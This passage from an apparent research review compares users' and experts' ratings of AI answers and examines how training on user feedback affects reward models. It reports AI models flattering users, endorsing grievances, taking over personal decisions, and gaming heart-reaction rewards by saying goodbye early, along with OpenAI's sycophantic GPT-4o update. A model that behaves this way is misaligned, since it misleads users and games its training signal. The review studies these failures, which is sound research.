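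GPT-4-Turbo had an unfair advantage in this comparison because it also decided what counted as an error. Voters would look insensitive to errors whether they missed a mistake or noticed it and didn't mind. Still, four of the researchers agreed with 85% of the errors it flagged, so most of the errors were probably real. The result also fits the crossword experiment, in which players thought well of a fluent model that gave wrong answers.

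### Comfort without agreement

Errors are easier to define in a crossword than in a reply to someone who is upset. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, separate three things that such a reply can do, and a single reply can do all of them:

- **Soothe:** comfort the person, calm them down or affirm their worth.
- **Reframe:** offer another interpretation, explain their reaction or gently question their moral judgment.
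- **Endorse:** agree with their account of why something happened or who is to blame, or intensify the emotion.

Suppose the tenant writes that the landlord is ignoring them on purpose. A soothing reply might acknowledge how miserable it is to wait in the cold for an answer. A reframing reply might suggest that the landlord could be away. An endorsing reply would agree that the landlord obviously doesn't care.

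Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. But the friend role increased endorsement (+0.21) and slightly reduced reframing (−0.08), while the therapist role did the opposite (−0.10 for endorsement and +0.22 for reframing).

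Ninety-four American adults then rated some of the replies without knowing that an AI had written them. They found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). They also looked for the three behaviors, and a majority of them identified 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. With so few instances, the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

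Despite the title, all of these raters were strangers reading replies to other people's posts, and the users who had written the posts took no part. Someone who had just complained about a landlord might be even less likely than these raters to notice that a reply had taken their side, or might notice at once because they knew what they had left out of the complaint.

The annotators recorded whether a reply endorsed the person's view, not whether it should have, so they weren't marking the replies down either. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be right when someone really has suffered unfair treatment. The annotators also often disagreed about endorsement (kappa 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing). The 60% figure counts only the instances on which they agreed, so it probably leaves out many of the harder ones.

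The similar helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence of a blind spot than they appear. Across the full set of replies, the friend agreed with the person's interpretation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. If raters took a full point off for such agreement, and the same gap held in the replies they saw, the friend's average would fall by only 0.13 points relative to the therapist's. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.5 points as equivalent, so they could have found equivalence even if the raters had noticed every instance.

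The therapist replies suggest that an assistant can agree less without losing approval, at least among strangers. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant lost approval, possibly because it was instructed to challenge people's reasoning but not to comfort them first.

### Approval before and after acting on advice

Users may also change their minds about an answer once they have acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The study examined whether an AI might lead someone to believe something false, make a moral judgment for them, or take over a personal decision such as what to write to a partner. It calls these forms of "disempowerment potential". Severe cases are rare, occurring in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, according to Anthropic's summary.

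Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI classifier flagged the ones with moderate or severe potential for harm. For all three kinds of harm, users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general.

When the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened, users who had acted on the AI's decisions or adopted its moral judgments gave a thumbs up much less often than average. Many who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude wrote that they regretted it. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed no regret.

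A user's later regret is better evidence that their approval was a mistake than a stranger's disapproval is. If a tenant sends an angry letter drafted by the assistant and regrets it the next day, they are judging by their own values, with more information than before. But users can't regret believing something false until they find out that it is false. They need someone who can check, and the classifier couldn't always do so. For example, it may be impossible to tell from a transcript alone whether a user's relatives really are hiding money from them.

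Sharma and colleagues, however, compared different conversations rather than the same people before and after. The classifier often relied on expressions of regret to decide that harm had occurred, so low ratings in that group follow partly from how the researchers defined the group. People who sent a drafted message and were happy with the result had less reason to come back and say so. The data therefore can't show how often someone who approves of a draft later regrets sending it. A developer could find out by asking users to rate the same draft again a week later.

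The ratings also cover whole conversations, and only those that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues add that people may simply want to let the AI decide. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, using 360 prompts written to encourage an assistant to take over. Users appeared to like responses that did so, but choosing the responses that the model scored highest neither increased nor reduced this behavior by much.

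### When experts like the same answers

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of expertise, because none of the raters had asked the questions. The researchers took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists answer, and paired each question with a therapist's answer and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, and the researchers didn't mention AI until the ratings were finished.

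Both groups preferred the AI's answers, rating them clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. The evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were so few of them, and most of their results would not remain statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. But if professional knowledge by itself made people mark down AI answers, the therapists should have tended to prefer their colleagues' answers, and they didn't.

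However, the researchers had checked all the answers for harmful content beforehand, so the therapists had no dangerous advice to catch, which is where their training would matter most. The therapists also had reservations that didn't show up in their ratings, since someone can reasonably like three answers without trusting the system to write the next one. 70% said they were "extremely unlikely" to recommend an AI to patients for the kind of advice a therapy session provides.

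Medical consultations offer a better test, because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. Google's AMIE is an experimental AI that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* describes a study in which trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and primary care physicians by text. The actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 25 of 26 measures, and specialist physicians who reviewed the consultations rated it higher on 30 of 32. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, so both groups preferred the more accurate source.

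The actors and specialists answered somewhat different questions. In an earlier version, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the actors' forms were mainly about communication, while the specialists also judged the diagnosis and plan that followed each consultation. Both groups preferred AMIE on average, but the totals don't show whether an actor and a specialist agreed about any particular consultation. Actors also don't have a patient's worries about being ill.

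A newer version of AMIE works over video. According to *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), its first choice of diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for primary care physicians. Clinicians rated it at least as good as the physicians in all six areas they assessed. The actors preferred it for assessing and explaining their condition. They leaned slightly toward the physicians for building rapport, which an expert looking only at the diagnosis would miss, but this difference was not statistically significant.

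In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) replaced the actors with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient discussed their own complaint with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. The patients were very satisfied, and their doctors, who received a transcript of the chat before the appointment, found AMIE's output useful. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%.

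A physician watched every chat and talked to these patients afterwards to correct any errors before they filled in the questionnaire, so they had some expert help with their ratings. Clinicians did find one weakness in AMIE. They judged its plans for managing the illness less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors' plans, without knowing who had written which. But Brodeur and colleagues never showed patients those plans, so this isn't a case of patients approving of something experts marked down.

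### Are experts the better raters?

When users and experts disagree, we can't tell who is right without something else to check their ratings against, which few of these studies have.

| Study | Who gave approval | Had they asked? | Outside judgment | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflicts | Participants | Yes | None | None |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | Participants | No | Reddit users | None |
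| Naveed and Fain | Participants | Yes, on set topics | AI grader, for emails only | Accuracy on a different task |
| Li and colleagues | Arena voters | Yes | GPT-4-Turbo | Researchers' review of the errors |
| Chi and colleagues | Members of the public | No | Two clinically trained annotators | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users | Yes | AI classifier | Regret, if the user expressed it |
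| Wang, Keedy and colleagues | Members of the public | No | Therapists | None |
| AMIE by text, with actors | Actors | Yes, in a role | Specialist physicians | Diagnosis set by the scenario |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Patients | Yes | Clinicians | Diagnosis in the medical record |

In the two rows where answers were checked against a diagnosis, experts and the people in the conversation both approved. The strongest warnings about users' approval come from studies with weaker checks or none, and several of these studies had no human expert. Users probably still overrate some answers, since they can't mark down a mistake they don't see. But nobody has yet checked which group was right across a large set of answers that users liked and experts disliked.

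Experts also disagree with each other, and not only about endorsement. Physicians who compared answers to other physicians' questions often disagreed with each other, so a user who disagrees with one expert might have agreed with another.

Approval can also reflect a real benefit that experts don't measure. A patient who finds an assistant respectful may tell it more about their symptoms. A tenant who feels listened to may calm down enough to write a sensible message. People's willingness to return to a sycophantic assistant may be a sign of dependence, as Cheng and colleagues treat it, but people also return to advisers who have helped them. Distinguishing dependence from benefit would require following people for longer than one conversation.

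Whose rating to trust probably depends on who can check the answer. A doctor is better able than a patient to notice a missed diagnosis. The person who sent a message is the best judge of whether it sounded like them, especially after getting a reply. But neither users nor experts are well placed to judge who was at fault in a quarrel. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, for example, the tenant has a stake in the answer, and a counselor reading the transcript hasn't heard from the landlord.

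## What follows for reward models, and does training on users' own ratings do better?

Random rating mistakes mostly make a reward model learn users' real preferences more weakly. But if outsiders share a misunderstanding, the model can learn the opposite of what users prefer, and more labels from the same outsiders won't correct it.

Training on people's own ratings has produced assistants that they prefer, by about 4 to 6 points out of 100 in a blind test with 530 participants. It also made those assistants more sycophantic. None of the studies trained two assistants on the same responses, one with users' ratings and the other with outsiders', so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from asking the users themselves.

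### Random mistakes and shared misunderstandings

If d is a short answer's score minus a long answer's score, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a labeller will prefer the short answer with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

If labellers actually choose the short answer in a share p of comparisons, the average penalty during training is

−p ln(P) − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

The slope of this penalty as d changes is P − p, so the penalty is lowest when the prediction P equals the actual share p. Training therefore pushes the difference in scores toward

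d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 70% of tenants who ask for a message to their landlord prefer a short one. A reward model trained on their ratings will score the short message higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

Suppose outsiders share this preference but accidentally flip 20% of their labels. They choose the short message in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons, and the learned difference shrinks to 0.49. A second group of outsiders makes no such errors but thinks a message to a landlord should be thorough, and prefers the long one 60% of the time.

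| Who labels the pairs | Share choosing the short message | Learned difference | Higher-scoring message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 70% | +0.85 | Short |
| Outsiders who make random mistakes | 62% | +0.49 | Short |
| Outsiders who prefer the long message | 40% | −0.41 | Long |

More data solves the first group's problem. A 95% confidence interval excludes an even split after about 63 of their labels, compared with about 20 of the users' labels. With the second group, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

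Random mistakes can still do harm if they are more common for some qualities than for others. Suppose users value a friendly tone at 0.85 and a list of earlier faults at 0.60, and the message has room for only one. If outsiders judge the list accurately but make random mistakes about tone on 20% of pairs, the reward model will score tone at only 0.49, and the assistant will write the list even though users would prefer the friendly tone.

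A reward model trained on users' own ratings can still serve users with minority preferences badly. In the example, 30% of tenants wanted the long message, but a model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response will score the short one higher for everybody.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts from users' own ratings. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the participant-rated datasets. When scoring unseen pairs, these models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and whether the response complied with the request. They also memorized many easy pairs, in which one response was clearly better, although the difficult pairs would have been more useful.

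### People preferred models trained on their own earlier ratings

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, about two years after they had rated the original responses. The 530 people who took part, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preference data.
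- The pooled model was the generic model with further training on the ratings of PRISM participants in general.
- The individual model had similar training but also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it used when talking to that person.
- The prompted model received a written description of the participant. For some people this gave only facts such as age and employment, and for others it included a summary of their preferences.

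Kirk and colleagues trained the pooled and individual models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula but defines a response's score as

β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The two probabilities are how likely the assistant is to write the response after and before training, and β is a constant. Mistaken labels therefore have the same effects as in the landlord example.

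Each participant had conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They wrote one opening message and chose the best of the four answers. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The last three columns of the table compare each model with the generic one.

| Model | Share of opening choices | Odds of ranking first after the conversation | Rating (out of 100) | Weekly price people would pay |
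|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 times | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 times | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 times | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The prices were hypothetical, but they ranked the models in the same order as the other measures. The pooled and individual models also kept their advantage when people talked about their emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not included.

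Participants' individual ratings added little. People rated the individual model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, and the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after the conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted somewhat to individuals, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things.

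The prompted model did badly largely because it wrote the shortest answers. It was also a small model with fairly basic instructions, so the result doesn't show that written descriptions would fail with the best current models.

### What the extra training changed

The two models trained on PRISM gave opening answers that were, on average, 71 characters longer than those of the other two. For each additional 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose an answer were 1.57 times as high. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, but the individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one.

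An AI grader scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two PRISM-trained models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 higher for specificity. Among answers of equal length, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

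On average, participants rated the two PRISM-trained models about 7 points higher than the other two. Multiplying the change in each trait by its association with ratings gives rough estimates of 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These associations don't prove cause, but they suggest that flattery was a minor reason for the preference. Sycophantic responses also had a modest advantage in HUMAINE votes.

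A small advantage can still compound over several rounds of training. If developers collect new ratings on the more sycophantic model and train on those, the next model may be even more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues warn about this cycle, though they tested only one round.

### Why this is not a clean test of own ratings against outside ratings

Unlike the generic model, the pooled and individual models were trained on PRISM, so their advantage could have come from training on conversations similar to the ones participants had later. Strangers' labels for the same PRISM responses might have produced much of the improvement.

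Comparing the pooled and individual models doesn't settle this either. The pooled model was trained mostly on other people's ratings, but those people were rating answers to their own prompts, so they knew what they had wanted. The small gap between the two models suggests that participants had a lot in common, but it doesn't show that a stranger reading their prompts would have rated the answers as they did.

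A clean test would need one more model, a copy of the generic model trained on strangers' labels for the PRISM pairs, with nothing else changed. Participants could then compare it blind with the pooled model. Checks of factual accuracy would show whether either set of labels had made the answers worse in ways that participants couldn't see.

### Simulated users as a substitute

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's background, stated values and description of how an AI should behave. GPT-4o identified the participant's favorite model 40.1% of the time when it read that person's four conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations with the models instead. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

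Participants' scores and rankings agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time. But people gave both in one sitting and might have been less consistent a month later, so the true gap between GPT-4o and the participants' consistency may be smaller.

GPT-4o did poorly partly because the order in which it saw the models affected its rankings. When it judged participants' conversations, it ranked the first model best 33.8% of the time and the last model best 15.0% of the time. When it judged its own conversations with the models, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. A developer could reduce this bias by repeating each judgment with the models in several orders.

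Averaging the simulated rankings gave nearly the same result as averaging the human ones, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but a correlation across only four models is a weak test. When given the participants' conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the individual one, so it got the closest comparison wrong.

Developers who test only with simulated users may also miss sycophancy that builds up during a conversation. In the human conversations, when either the person or the model became more sycophantic, the other tended to become slightly more so in the next turn. In the simulated conversations, the model became less sycophantic after the simulated user became more so.

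### Learning from what users say next

Few users rate responses, but many explain what was wrong in their next message. For example, a tenant who replies "too formal, we get on well" has said both what was wrong with the response and why. Several projects have tried to turn such remarks into training data.

*WildFeedback*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), is an early example. They used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, for signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction. About 13% of the conversations contained such signs. In each preference pair, the worse response was the one the user had complained about. To produce the better one, GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want, and a model wrote a new response from that summary.

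Shi and colleagues trained three small models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on a similar amount of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 picks the better response without any user feedback. The models trained on users' complaints usually did better. On requests from users outside the training data, one of them won 45.5% of comparisons with its UltraFeedback counterpart and lost 38.8%. However, one version of the Qwen 2 model did slightly worse on two of the three standard benchmarks, so the paper isn't quite right to call the improvement consistent.

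Users neither chose nor saw the better responses in these pairs, and GPT-4 also judged the finished models. The two datasets contained different prompts too, so this was not a clean comparison of users' own and outsiders' ratings.

### Does the user's complaint improve the next answer?

A new response may be better only because a stronger model wrote it. Two studies from 2025 therefore compared new responses written with and without the user's complaint, and reached different conclusions.

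Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained two small models on each kind of response, using conversations from two public collections. Using the complaints led to higher scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lower scores in all four on WildBench, where requests are harder and usually spell out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suspect that training a model to act on unstated wishes makes it follow explicit instructions less closely.

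The result may also depend on what the judge can see. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the two kinds of new response on Chatbot Arena conversations. The response written using the user's complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model could not see the complaint. It won 48% of the time when the model could see it, which was still no better than the other response. Without seeing the complaint, an outsider can easily mark down a change that the user asked for.

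Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found a clearer benefit. An AI judge read a user's earlier conversations and compared new responses with ChatGPT's original ones. A model trained on responses rewritten using users' complaints won 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on responses rewritten without them. On two standard benchmarks, where the judge knew nothing about the user, the advantage was about one point or less. This is what you would expect if users' complaints mainly teach a model about things an outsider can't see.

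Human raters preferred the new model to the model it was trained from in 72.6% of comparisons, but there were only ten raters, and they judged samples from other people's conversations. They also didn't compare the new model with the one trained without the complaints, so the evidence that the complaints themselves help still depends on an AI judge's estimate of what the user would have thought.

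### The noise in users' remarks

Researchers disagree about what some remarks mean. If the tenant replies "can you add the dates?", they may be annoyed that the dates were missing, or pleased with the draft and improving it. Jin and colleagues treat a request for more detail as a sign of dissatisfaction, but *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts relevant follow-up questions as a sign that the response was good.

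People's behavior can be even harder to interpret. In *PRISM-X*, behavior such as which model people spoke to first or wrote to most matched their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time.

Praise can also be a poor training signal. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users sometimes praised a model for helping with something it should have refused. Jin and colleagues used conventional reward models to remove poor prompts and rewrites. With this filter, training on complaints raised the win rate in their user-based test by 23.4 points, but without it the gain was only 2.5 points. In effect, they relied on outside ratings to decide which of the users' own remarks to learn from.

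Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from WildChat, each with a label from 1 to 4 that an AI had inferred from the user's later messages. It did better than eight conventional reward models on tests that required choosing a correct answer over a more polished wrong one. On the hardest of these, it chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the others. At predicting people's preferences, it scored 62.5%, within the others' range of 59% to 65%. The new reward model was also built on a more recent language model than the others, which may explain some of its advantage.

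Refusals were the most sensitive part of the data. Peng and colleagues had an AI look for complaints about justified refusals, and it corrected 572 labels, or about 0.3% of the total. In tests with a smaller version of the reward model, these corrections raised the share of harmful requests for which it preferred a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. Peng and colleagues emphasize this increase, but the corrections also lowered the share of harmless requests for which the model preferred a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Conventional reward models have problems with refusals too, often giving low scores to the kinds that people mind least.

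Data from a more varied set of users helped in both projects. Peng and colleagues got better reward models when they drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues also got better results with data from 1,268 users than with data from ten.

### Training for heart reactions

Meta has tested combining users' own ratings with outsiders' ratings in a working product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model to predict which of Meta AI's responses would receive a heart from the user, and two others on annotators' ratings of helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the assistant, giving the hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and ran each version on at least a million user prompts.

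| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Score for helpfulness | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts amounts to roughly 28 more per 100,000 responses, because users gave hearts to only about one response in 1,000. We don't know what users who gave no hearts thought of the responses.

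The version trained most heavily to earn hearts was more cheerful and sometimes said goodbye before the conversation was over. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned to predict when people give hearts, which isn't the same as learning what makes a response good. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

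Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage means little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The difference of 0.25 is more informative. If it is on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, annotators would prefer a typical response from the original version about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss in quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

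On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released such a model, a new version of GPT-4o, to everyone using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't publish a separate test of each change, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

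Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped a launch. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

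The experts had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the averages from the user test, though they hadn't identified exactly what it was. Users also helped expose it. OpenAI monitored their feedback and other signals over the weekend, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28. People may have liked single responses at first, even though many of them didn't want a model that behaved that way overall.

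In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let concerns about behavior block a release even when user tests looked good.

### Using own and outside ratings together

Outside ratings are easier to collect in large numbers, so one sensible approach is to keep them and use a small sample of own ratings to correct them. Search engineers at Bing did something similar when they chose an AI labeller by how well it matched searchers' own ratings. For assistants, a simple correction is

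corrected average = users' average on the sample + (outsiders' average on all pairs − outsiders' average on the sample)

Suppose users choose the short message in 70% of 100 sampled pairs, while outsiders choose it in 43% of that sample and in 40% of all pairs. The corrected figure for users across all pairs is 70% + (40% − 43%) = 67%. The outsiders' labels still help, because they suggest that the short messages in the sample were slightly better than usual.

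This correction is right on average, but with only a few own ratings it can be far off, however many outside labels the developer adds. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, get around this by accepting a little bias in exchange for less random error. With plenty of outside labels, the best weight for the correction is

w = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the systematic difference between the two kinds of rating, n is the number of users' own ratings, and S is the variation in those ratings that the outside ratings don't predict. A weight of 1 applies the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the outside ratings.

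In the landlord example, B is 0.30. If the outsiders' labels don't help predict which tenants want which message, S is 0.21. With 100 ratings from users, w is 0.98, so the developer should rely almost entirely on the users' ratings. If the two groups differed by only 2 percentage points, w would be 0.16, and the developer should rely mainly on the outsiders' ratings. A small sample of users' ratings is therefore most valuable where outsiders are badly wrong.

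Frankel and colleagues used the method to correct AI labels with human ones. Using it to correct outsiders' ratings with users' own still needs testing. It would also treat users' ratings as the truth, so it would reproduce their preference for flattery. B probably differs between coding questions, refusals and personal messages, so a single correction for all of them could improve some and make others worse.

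A few hundred ratings for each kind of request may be enough to find the worst problems. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's choices between answers to arena prompts. On 195 coding pairs, a public reward model picked the answer people preferred 57% of the time and a proprietary one 74%. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the public model was barely distinguishable from guessing. On 120 math pairs, the figures were 71% and 88%. A developer looking only at an average across subjects might not notice how weak the public model was on code.

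Users' own ratings should come from a random sample of users. Those who volunteer a heart or a complaint are unusual, and a correction based on their ratings would apply their habits to everyone else. Random sampling wouldn't make people rate more carefully, but Cai and Li point out that users often know more about their subject than hired annotators do, which is a good reason to ask them even if they occasionally rate carelessly.

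Accuracy needs its own test, using answers that someone has checked. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding heart reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high, and a developer could likewise reward satisfaction only when a response is accurate. This is better than adding the accuracy and satisfaction scores together, which would let a response's charm make up for its errors. For example, a tenant would judge whether a letter to the landlord had the right tone, but the letter would get no credit for its tone if a housing lawyer found that it cited a rule that didn't apply.
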